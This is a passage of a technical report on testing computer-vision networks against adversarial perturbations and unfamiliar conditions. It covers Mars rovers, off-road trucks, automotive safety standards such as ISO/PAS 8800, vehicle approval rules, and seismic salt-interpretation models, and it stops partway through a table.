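On Mars, a terrain map helps a rover avoid ground where it could get stuck. *Towards Safer Planetary Exploration* (2024) describes a network that labels soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks. Sand and big rocks are the most dangerous. The software then assigns each class a penalty and uses the resulting map to plan a route. If the network labels sand as soil, the sand gets a low penalty and the route may cross it. The developers had only 670 synthetic images for training and testing combined, and they shrank each from 1,024 to 256 pixels across, so a rock 12 pixels wide became 3 pixels wide.

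*MANTLE* (2026) describes AI4Mars, a dataset of 35,000 real rover images with about 326,000 labels from volunteers and other online contributors. Rover planners and scientists made another 1,500 labels for validation. Unfamiliar terrain is a stronger reason to test these models than attacks are, because an attacker has no practical way to put a patch in front of a Mars rover. A rover can stop when a prediction is uncertain, but if it gets stuck in sand, nobody can pull it out.

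Deoli, Vierling, Kumar and Berns (2024) studied forest tracks and rough ground in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*. They merged two datasets into 1,442 images with ten classes and attacked two networks with PGD, limiting either the L2 norm of the perturbation or the change to each pixel value. U-Net had an IoU of 69% on clean validation images, and 48% and 39% on test images under the two attacks. LinkNet also had 69% on the clean images, and 60% and 58% on the attacked ones.

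These losses are hard to interpret because the clean and attacked scores come from different images, and the team lists a budget of 10 for adversarial training without giving a unit or the number of steps. The attack was probably weak, because after adversarial training U-Net scored 71% under the L2 attack, higher than the normally trained network's score on clean images.

Their main question was whether the training images themselves make a network vulnerable. An earlier theory holds that images contain robust features, which stay useful under attack, and non-robust ones, which predict the right label but which a small perturbation can reverse. To remove the second kind, Deoli and colleagues replaced each training image x with a new image:

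x_R = argmin over z of ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂

Here g(x) is the output of the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The search starts from a different, randomly chosen training image and changes it until its output from that layer is as close as possible to g(x). The new image is given the labels of x. The team then trained ordinary networks on the new images.

On the original validation images, these networks scored 57% to 60%, about 10 points lower than before. Deoli and colleagues call these scores misleading, as the label maps looked worse than the scores suggest. They attribute the poor results to ambiguous classes and too little data. Another possible cause is that segmentation labels are tied to positions in the image, so if traces of the starting image remain, a patch of its grass may be labelled as gravel. The team did not attack the networks trained on the new images,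 so the study does not show whether changing the dataset makes a model less vulnerable.

The work is meant for the Unimog U5023, an off-road truck. An earlier system for the truck uses the segmented surface to estimate how much the wheels will slip, because a small change in grip can cause a sudden change in speed. It compares this estimate with the surface type recorded in OpenStreetMap. A wrong label can therefore show up as a disagreement with the map, at least on tracks whose surface is recorded correctly.

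## A safety argument for a car's perception model under ISO/PAS 8800

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers usually organise theirs around standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full standard.

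### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Three older standards divide up the ways a car's electronics can cause harm, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds to two of them:

| Document | What it covers | Example in a perception system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory error corrupts the label map |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies | The network works as built but labels a pedestrian in fog as road |
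| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity | Someone alters the images on their way to the network |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components, extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | The developer sets a limit on missed pedestrians, then trains and tests the network against it |

NHTSA's complaint about robotaxis at emergency scenes used the vocabulary of ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality). *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes misclassification by an object detector as a typical SOTIF hazard. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer looks for unknown unsafe situations, then changes the system until the known ones are safe.

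According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), hazard analysis stays under the vehicle-level standards. Work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts once engineers have assigned safety requirements to the AI component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates battery charge, but leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A perception model that uses cameras does rely on complex sensors, so it needs all three standards.

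### Where an adversarial perturbation belongs

Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, but *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) describes that standard as covering the management of security risk, with specific attacks out of scope. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes malicious attacks, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. ISO's table of publications related to ISO/PAS 8800 does not list ISO/SAE 21434.

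Security and safety teams can therefore both do their jobs and still miss a network's weakness to adversarial perturbations. Suppose the security team considers an attacker who changes pixels in the camera's digital image by 1/255, or one brightness level. The attack needs access to the car's internal data, so the team rates it as hard to carry out and accepts the risk. The safety team never considers the attack because attacks are outside its standard. Neither team records that the network loses nearly all its mIoU under this change.

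To close this gap, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two analyses. Both teams start from the same description of the perception system and the same list of network weaknesses. In one example, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road. The safety analysis treats this as a possible crash with no driver to take over. The security analysis rates the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. It recommends adversarial training and tests with physical objects. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data.

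A safety team can also treat the network's sensitivity as a functional insufficiency, whether or not an attacker triggers it. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* adapts the SOTIF process to find out which parts of a system fail when an attacker compromises a sensor. However, SOTIF weighs hazards by how likely they are. Without an attacker, the exact perturbation that PGD finds will almost never occur, so it adds almost nothing to the estimated risk. It matters to a safety team mainly if it points to failures in ordinary conditions, and the evidence for that is mixed.

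*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes two planned supplements to the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, one on assurance levels and attack feasibility and the other on security testing. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, already requires safety arguments to address adversarial vulnerabilities.

### From missed stop signs to a test score

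The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published a worked example of the ISO/PAS 8800 process. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a network that draws boxes around traffic signs and names them. The requirements become more specific at each stage:

| Stage | Requirement or evidence |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
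| Component | Detects stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, places them within 1.2 metres of their true position, and limits false detections |
| Model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the listed conditions |
| Data | Images that are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced and complete |
| Verification | Tests on images from people who did not develop the model |

Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more signs, makes fewer false detections and places boxes more accurately. The listed conditions are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Hawkins divides the assurance argument into five fragments covering the safety requirements, the model requirements, the data, the choice of model and the verification results.

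The first step is the least documented. Hawkins explains that the 95% depends on how many misses are acceptable, how often the car meets a stop sign, the frame rate, the speed and the brakes, but he gives no values for them, so readers cannot check the figure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already done this step, which turns the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. It argues that no one has done so for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

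Another problem is that the 95% requirement, read literally, applies to frames and not to signs. A network that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, and never detects the twentieth, still meets it if each sign is in view for equally long. On roads with one stop sign per mile, that network would miss 50 signs completely per 1,000 miles. A tracker can fill in for scattered misses, but not for a sign the network never detects. The limit on false detections appears to allow them in 1% of frames. At 36 frames per second, that is about one every three seconds, so later software would have to filter out nearly all of them.

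Hawkins uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom. Developers remove the signs that do not apply there and add synthetic images of heavy rain, which is too rare in the originals. They justify using another camera by its comparable performance and identical resolution. That is weaker evidence than a test on British roads, because segmentation models can perform much worse in a new place.

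To meet the completeness requirement, the dataset must include images of every viable combination of conditions. The levels Hawkins lists give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. That leaves an average of about 30 images per combination, which is less than one per type of sign. Some combinations are impossible, but even a modest list of conditions produces more combinations than a large dataset can cover.

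Developers then train many candidate versions of YOLO, a fast object detector, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Of those that meet the requirements, they pick the one that best balances missed signs against false detections. The verification set includes hard combinations such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The selected model keeps an mAP of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. Hawkins intends this test to show that the model spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but he gives no human score and does not say what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5.

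Robustness in this example means tolerance of weather, light and obscured or damaged signs. It does not cover adversarial perturbations or patches, although researchers who attack perception models often target stop signs. The example is a simplified illustration and does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so the omission does not show that a real assurance case could leave out adversarial tests.

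### The same chain for a label map

A segmentation network produces no boxes, so a developer would need to replace the mAP requirement of 0.90. An mIoU of 0.90 would not work, because PSPNet scored only 0.79 on clean Cityscapes images in the tests by Nesti and colleagues, and a network that met the requirement could still miss a pedestrian. The safety check by Cheng and colleagues is a better starting point because it converts pixels into physical sizes.

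In their example, an object 10 metres tall fills the 1,080 rows of the image at a distance of 50 metres, so one pixel covers 0.93 centimetres. Suppose the car has to stop for a pedestrian in its path from 50 km/h. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², it needs about 33 metres. If the network has to recognise people from 50 metres away, the car has 17 metres to spare, or 1.2 seconds. A hypothetical set of requirements could then look like this:

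| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stops for any pedestrian in its path at up to 50 km/h |
| Perception | The system recognises pedestrians in the path from 50 metres |
| Label map | In the area that matters, every square of at least 20 × 20 pixels has fewer than half its pixels wrong |
| Time | The label map never fails this check for more than one second at a stretch |

At 50 metres, 20 pixels span 18.5 centimetres, so an adult 1.7 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide covers about 184 by 54 pixels. If the network misses the whole person, every pixel in a square on the torso is wrong and the map fails.

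Cheng and colleagues used the same square size and limit in their own test, but first discarded harmless errors in two steps. They ignored everything outside a region at the bottom centre of the image, covering 70% of the image's height and 60% of its width. They also ignored wrong pixels on an object's outline if the network had given them the label from the other side of the outline.

Larger squares need checking too. Cheng and colleagues show a pattern in which no 2 × 2 square has more than one wrong pixel (a fraction of 0.25), but one 3 × 3 square has four (0.44), which exceeds a limit of 0.4. Checking every size would be slow, so their method starts from the total number of wrong pixels. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels and the limit is one half, no square 142 pixels wide can fail, because it contains 20,164 pixels. The method then finds the largest number of wrong pixels in any square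 141 pixels wide, uses that number to calculate the next size worth checking, and repeats.

Two Cityscapes images illustrate the check. The network labelled 86% of pixels correctly in one and 84% in the other, but only the one with 86% failed. This shows that accuracy can rank images wrongly, but two images chosen as illustrations can't show how often that happens.

Each setting needs its own justification in an assurance case. A limit of one half would pass a pedestrian with 49% of the pixels wrong throughout. Only a test with the actual tracker and planner can show whether the car would still stop. The fixed region leaves out a person at the edge of the image who is about to step into the road, so deriving the region from the planned path and the movements of people nearby would be safer. Cheng and colleagues also count all errors equally, although a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a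 cyclist will probably still brake. They leave developers to add weights.

For adversarial testing, a developer can attack the image within a stated budget and apply the same check to the resulting label map. The attack should concentrate on the car's path, since an attack that maximises errors over the whole image may mostly cause errors in sky and buildings, making the network look safer than it is. A normally trained PSPNet would almost certainly fail even under a whole-image attack. With a budget of a quarter of a brightness level, its pixel accuracy is about 7%, and if all those correct pixels lay inside the region that matters, more than 80% of the region would still be wrong. In the assurance case for such a network, the developer cannot claim that it withstands pixel-level attacks and has to argue instead that attackers cannot reach the image data, or that other sensors and software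 keep the car safe when the label map is wrong.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish a complete safety argument, but Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built for a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and the stages together require 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

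SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A YOLO network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and if it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data. The operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system should work, is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

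Borg and colleagues require the network to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. They also require that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. This second requirement largely closes the loophole in the stop-sign example, because people the network never detects can account for no more than 1% of sequences. It is also stricter than the 7% limit for scattered errors. If misses were independent, a network that missed 7% of the time would pass only 96% of sequences, and it would need a miss rate of about 3% to reach 99%.

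The robustness requirements cover a pedestrian's upright pose, size and appearance, and every situation in the ODD. To test these, the team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures, varying speed, direction and distance. They reserved the child, the construction worker and one of the businesswomen for verification. This is a fair test of whether the network recognises people who look different from those in its training data, although all eight figures come from the same simulator.

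None of these requirements sets a perturbation budget. Because ISO 21448 excludes attacks, Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority and did not discuss it. They chose their test scenarios from a regular grid and suggest adding a directed search for failures.

The anomaly detector does little to fill this gap. The system uses it only after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it can prevent braking for a cone mistaken for a pedestrian but cannot recover a person the network missed, including one hidden by an attack.

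### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks about robustness

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of machine learning but does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It includes sections on metrics and thresholds and on methods for testing AI components, as well as an annex on typical performance metrics. An annex in a draft from August 2024 also lists "robust learning" among its training measures. The annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance rather than requirements.

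According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses lack of robustness directly and recommends robustness testing, redundancy and data augmentation. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which considers language models in cars, summarises the suggested robustness testing as an evaluation of a model on a well-defined task. That leaves the task and the type of disturbance open. Hawkins lists a requirement that every test case have pass or fail criteria, so developers must set a pass mark, which they derive from their own safety requirements.

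None of these accounts mentions a prescribed attack, perturbation budget or minimum score, and ISO/PAS 8800 probably contains none. ISO writes in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. ISO refers developers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a general report on neural networks, for more on robustness. GuardAI's *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) screened 886 standards and identified that report and its second part as directly applicable to robustness.

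### Who should set the pass mark

A fixed pass mark would ignore what the rest of the car can do. Missing a sign in 5% of frames may be harmless in a car with a tracker and a good map, but dangerous in one that brakes in response to a single frame. Requiring robustness to attacks at 8/255 might also lead to cars whose perception is worse in ordinary traffic, because the networks that withstood such attacks in the tests by Halmosi and colleagues had lost about half of their mIoU on clean images. A prescribed attack would also become outdated quickly, as stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned earlier robustness figures.

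The argument against letting developers decide is that they would choose both the test and the pass mark while under commercial pressure to release the product. Even careful teams borrow numbers, as Borg and colleagues did when they took their 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance, although they then checked that it suited SMIRK. A company in a hurry could skip that check, or leave out adversarial tests and cite published examples that do the same. If two companies use different test images, an assessor cannot tell from scores of 0.90 and 0.95 which car is safer.

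A common reporting rule would avoid most of the drawbacks of a common pass mark. Developers would choose their own thresholds but would have to report how they derived them from the vehicle's acceptable risk, how many pedestrians or signs the model missed entirely in the tests, and the budget and full settings of any adversarial test. A developer could still choose a lenient threshold, but an assessor could see and challenge it. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, so its committee could add such a rule.

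## What vehicle approval rules require

In Europe, a carmaker must get each new type of vehicle approved before selling it. National approval authorities grant this type approval, often with the help of testing organisations they appoint, called technical services. Many of the technical requirements come from UN regulations drawn up under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

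Four sets of rules now in force affect a camera model, three from UNECE and one from the EU. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver can look away until the system asks them to take over. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance, in which the driver stays responsible. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. A fifth set, UN Regulation 185, is nearly complete.

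| Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since January 2021; applies to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | In force since September 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022; latest amendment in force since 24 March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft; adoption due at the end of January 2027 |

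None of the four vehicle approval rules in force appears to require a manufacturer to show that its perception model withstands adversarial perturbations or patches. They do require risk assessments, audits and tests that could reveal such a weakness if someone checks for it.

### Cybersecurity approval

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers every threat listed in Annex 5 and any other relevant risk.

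Annex 5 lists dozens of examples, from stolen encryption keys to infected USB sticks, but does not mention cameras, neural networks or adversarial examples. Two entries come close. Item 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, but the countermeasure listed for it, security controls on systems with remote access, does nothing about a poster beside the road. Item 32.1 includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A printed patch similarly feeds a misleading signal to a sensor that is working properly. But the annex classes the magnet as physical tampering and lists measures against unauthorised access, which do not stop someone who puts up a patch without touching the car.

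A better countermeasure is to compare data from different sources, which the annex suggests in its entries on falsified vehicle data. A car does this when it checks its camera against lidar.

The gaps in Annex 5 do not exempt a manufacturer from dealing with adversarial patches. If a listed countermeasure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another. Regulation 155 can therefore require a defence against adversarial input, but only once the manufacturer, or an assessor who challenges the manufacturer, has recognised such input as a relevant risk.

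The approval authority or its technical service checks the documents and then tests a vehicle by sampling. The sampling must be "focused but not limited to risks that are assessed as high". The manufacturer assesses the risks, so a risk it rates as low is less likely to be tested independently. The manufacturer must also do enough testing to verify that its security measures work. If the measure against altered images is an authenticated link between camera and computer, that testing shows whether an outsider can insert false frames, but not how the network would label them.

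Authorities must refuse to approve a vehicle if its risk assessment is incomplete or if they lack the information to judge its security. Before granting its first approval, each authority must upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database, where other authorities can comment on them. Italy's transport ministry, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, set out its approach in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). If one authority began asking for adversarial tests of camera models, the others would see this and could do the same.

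### Audits and track tests for automated driving

Regulation 157 has explicit requirements for perception. Its original version, which allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, required the system to sense the road and traffic at least 46 metres ahead and across the neighbouring lanes. At 60 km/h, a car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds. Later amendments raised the speed limit to 130 km/h.

A technical service audits the manufacturer's safety concept and runs track tests to see whether the whole system reacts to targets such as a stationary car and a crossing pedestrian. Regulation 157 refers to Regulation 155 for cyberattacks, so adversarial input falls under the manufacturer's risk assessment.

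The EU rules for fully automated vehicles are similar. Because these systems are so complex, the European Commission supplements performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". In a guidance report, the Commission's research centre (JRC, 2025) interprets the tests that approval authorities should carry out themselves.

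The Commission introduced the rules in 2022 for small series of vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removes the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. A weakness in one approved parking model could therefore affect far more cars, though a car at parking speed has more time to stop after a late detection.

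Under Regulation 171, the driver is the main safeguard, and the rules allow for an assistance system that may fail to recognise some conditions. Approval therefore does not require perception that works without supervision, and a network that misses a pedestrian because of an adversarial attack does not necessarily breach the approval. The driver may not catch such an error, however, because a driver who sees nothing odd in a patterned poster has no warning that the car is about to misread the scene.

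### The new UN regulation

UN Regulation 185 will cover systems from Level 3 upwards. The UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, unless more than one fifth of them object. A parallel global technical regulation exists for countries outside this approval system, and the United States can decide how much of it to adopt.

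The manufacturer will have to submit a safety case (another name for an assurance case) showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also have an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, including simulators, and monitor its vehicles after sale (UN News, 2026). At a WP.29 meeting in March, Japan's representative explained that the draft relies on these elements more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents.

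This allows adversarial testing but doesn't require it. A manufacturer could include attacks in its safety case and an assessor could ask for them, but the manufacturer could also leave them out and argue that other evidence is enough. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), pointing out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

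Japan has also raised the concern that end-to-end models make decisions that are hard to trace or reproduce. An assessor can compare a label map with the correct one, but a network that outputs only steering and braking produces no label map. Japan proposes identifying the issues before deciding whether such systems need separate requirements. This could take some time, since final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

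### A UN list that names adversarial input

A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems. The 2025 proposal to set up the group, catalogued in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, explained that approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. By April 2026 the group had listed 23 risks and matched them to documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU's AI Act, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

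Risk 6.1 on the draft list is "adversarial input manipulation". France supported keeping it in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which suggests that someone had proposed removing it. A July proposal would replace the risk-by-risk layout with a discussion of recurring themes, so adversarial input may lose its separate entry even if the topic stays. The group plans to submit a formal document in June 2027.

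That document will be guidance, so a manufacturer could ignore it without breaking any rule. It could still matter, because an assessor who has never heard of PGD is unlikely to ask about it. An entry naming PGD would give the assessor a reason to ask and make it harder for a manufacturer to call the risk irrelevant.

The Netherlands has proposed going further by requiring manufacturers to have an AI management system that controls their data, training, testing and model changes. This would regulate organisations rather than set technical requirements for models, which would avoid the need for AI test procedures for individual products. But Regulation 155 already works largely this way, and a company can have its process certified under it without anyone having tested its camera model against attacks.

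### The EU AI Act stops short of cars

The EU's AI Act addresses adversarial attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, the security measures must address tampering with training data and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a test attack or a minimum score, and because it requires these measures only "where appropriate", providers must judge which ones their systems need.

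Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act exempts AI in vehicles, aircraft and ships from most of its requirements because these products already have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker whose camera model fails under a perturbation of 1/255 does not breach Article 15, and no authority can refuse type approval on that ground alone.

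The arrangement spares carmakers two overlapping sets of checks, but it is weak because "taking into account" does not oblige the Commission to copy anything. This duty did not yet apply when the Commission amended its rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026, so a later amendment will give the first indication of how much of Article 15 carries over. The Commission could, for instance, require manufacturers to attack each safety-related camera model and report the results, or decide that Regulation 155 already covers the subject.

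### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation in addition to type approval. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself, the government must decide that it can do so safely and lawfully. The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

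The Act has no requirement specific to adversarial input, and its human benchmark is hard to apply to such input. A careful driver would not notice a change of one brightness level and would still stop for the pedestrian. The network does far worse than a human here, but this situation may never arise on a road. If regulators compare crash rates, an attack that nobody has carried out won't affect the result.

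Under the Act, giving regulators false safety information, or withholding information they require, can be a crime, which gives companies a strong reason to be honest about what they find. A company that has never tested its model has nothing to withhold, so the duty works best if regulators ask for specific tests. Type approval rules in Great Britain have also caught up with the EU's on cybersecurity. *UN R155 compliance*, by the vehicle security company VicOne, reports that Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

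China relies more on detailed mandatory standards. Its vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and sets technical requirements and tests for external connections, communications, software updates and data. None of these categories clearly covers how a camera-based neural network responds to a printed pattern. For driver assistance, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 that combines track tests, road tests and document checks. For automated driving, China told a UN meeting in January 2026 that its national rules add further, more detailed provisions to the draft global regulation.

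Detailed tests are easier to verify than a safety case, and China could add a printed adversarial patch to a track test more readily than an assessor could demand one under Regulation 185. But developers can tune a model to a published patch, so an authority would have to keep its patterns secret or generate new ones for each model. Generating new patterns requires access to the network or a close substitute.

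### One camera model on its way through European approval

A carmaker could build a motorway system under Regulation 157 around a camera network that labels the drivable road. The network might work well in ordinary conditions, but its mIoU could fall almost to zero under a perturbation of 1/255, as it did for the normally trained PSPNet.

| Step | How the weakness could come to light | How it could pass unseen |
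|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the security management system | The auditor asks whether the process covers attacks on neural networks | The auditor examines processes, not the network |
| Manufacturer's risk assessment | The team runs PGD on the network | The team decides that no one can reach the image data and rates the risk low |
| Authority's document check | The assessor asks for measurements behind the low rating | The documents describe a well-protected camera link |
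| Sampled security tests | The tester alters images beyond the protected link | The tester confirms that the link rejects false frames |
| Safety audit | The assessor asks how small input changes affect the labels | The safety team leaves attacks to the security team |
| Track tests | Very unlikely | The car stops for ordinary, unaltered targets |
| Monitoring after sale | Engineers investigate a run of unexplained errors | No attack happens, or an attack looks like an ordinary error |

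An adversarial attack is most likely to be tested in the manufacturer's own risk assessment, because running it would cost little compared with developing the car. But the manufacturer has less incentive to run it, because once the team records a weakness, the company must treat the risk or explain to an assessor why it is acceptable. A team that never runs the attack can submit a shorter file. An approval authority could change this by asking every applicant for the result.

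The carmaker may also have bought the network from a supplier that keeps the parameters secret. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to identify and manage supplier-related risks, but a carmaker without the parameters can run only black-box attacks, which may make the network look more robust than it is. In a paper, the UK and its approval agency discuss letting suppliers obtain separate approval for an automated driving system under Regulation 185. This would allow an independent audit at the supplier, which has the parameters, but they also warn that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers.

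Track tests can easily miss even ordinary failures if they are rare. If the system misses one pedestrian dummy in 100, it has an 82% chance of passing 20 independent runs without a miss. An authority would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. An adversarial perturbation will appear in these runs only if a tester adds it. A printed patch would be easier to add than altered pixels, but testing with one might reveal nothing about the network's weakness to small perturbations.

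Regulation 155 also requires a manufacturer to notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents behind its approval. Retraining the segmentation network after approval may be such a change. For example, a network retrained to improve its labels in rain may be more or less robust than the old one, and a manufacturer that never measured the robustness of either version cannot tell whether it has to report the update.

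## How geological models are checked before use

The most detailed published accounts of checks on salt models come from the oil company Shell and from TGS. In both, the developers designed the checks themselves, mainly to find out whether a network trained on old surveys would work on the next one. Neither account includes an adversarial test.

### Labels and training data at Shell

Shell funded a project to have networks draw 80% to 90% of the salt outline, leaving specialists more time for the difficult parts. The team trained separate networks for the top of the salt, its base and its overhangs, where salt juts out over sediment. The networks trace edges instead of filling in the salt, because later software turns the edges into a three-dimensional surface. The top edge has to follow positive amplitude peaks in the echo, and the base edge has to follow negative ones.

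At first, the team added more surveys and tried larger networks. The networks got better at finding clear edges, but false detections increased as the training data grew. Switching to PSPNet removed the shallow false detections but left breaks in the salt edge. The team then changed the training data:

- It thickened the label lines to cover one or two neighbouring peaks, so that a line drawn slightly off would still include the true edge.
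- It added image tiles without salt, about one for every four with salt, which reduced false detections deep in the image.
- It removed tiles where the label did not follow the echoes or where the image under the label contained too little information.
- For overhangs, it labelled the whole outline of the salt body, so that clear edges gave context for faint ones.

The networks that worked best were trained on much less data than the earlier ones but placed edges more accurately. In some difficult areas they left a gap where the earlier networks had drawn a wrong edge. A gap is the safer error because an interpreter can see it and fill it in, whereas a smooth line in the wrong place doesn't look like an error.

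The team shows these improvements in example images, without scores, and the data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the improvements. Removing difficult tiles from the training data seems reasonable, but developers should keep them in the test data because the next survey will contain similar areas.

### Predicting whether a new survey will work

A new survey arrives without labels, so the team cannot calculate a score for it. It checks the quality of the image instead, using a two-part "data conditioning" criterion. The first part sets a minimum for RMS contrast, which is the standard deviation of the amplitudes:

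C = √[ (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² ]

Here aᵢ is the amplitude at pixel i, ā is the average amplitude and n is the number of pixels. If the amplitudes alternate between +0.6 and −0.6, C is 0.6. If a filter shrinks them to +0.2 and −0.2, C falls to 0.2 and the salt edge is harder to see. The second part detects clipping, which cuts off the strongest peaks at a maximum value. The network uses these peaks to place the edge.

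If a survey fails the check, geophysicists can process it differently before they run the network. The team calls the criterion a reliable predictor in practice but does not publish the thresholds or how often the prediction was right. The criterion measures only image clarity, so a sharp image of unfamiliar rock can pass. It would probably miss an adversarial perturbation too. On Guo and colleagues' scale, a budget of 8/255 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and noise-like changes of that size raise RMS contrast by only about 2%.

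The team also applies common processing steps, at different settings, to surveys that the networks have not trained on, and records where performance becomes unacceptable. This gives users an operating range. A directed search over the same settings would be a stricter test, because a fixed list can miss a harmful combination.

### Holding out a whole survey

The easiest way to test a network is to set aside random slices of a labelled survey, but the network can then score well by memorising neighbouring slices. Neighbouring slices are often only 20 or 25 metres apart, while a salt body can be kilometres wide, so they look almost the same. If a developer randomly puts 80% of the slices into the training set, 96% of the test slices will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2²). The test slices also come from the same equipment and processing as the training slices.

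Warren, Kainkaryam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward generalized models for machine-learning-assisted salt interpretation in the Gulf of Mexico*, used a stricter test at TGS. They took nine surveys from the eastern Gulf, trained a network on eight and tested it on the ninth. They repeated this, retraining from scratch each time, until every survey had been the test survey once.

| Test survey, from worst to best | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
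|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
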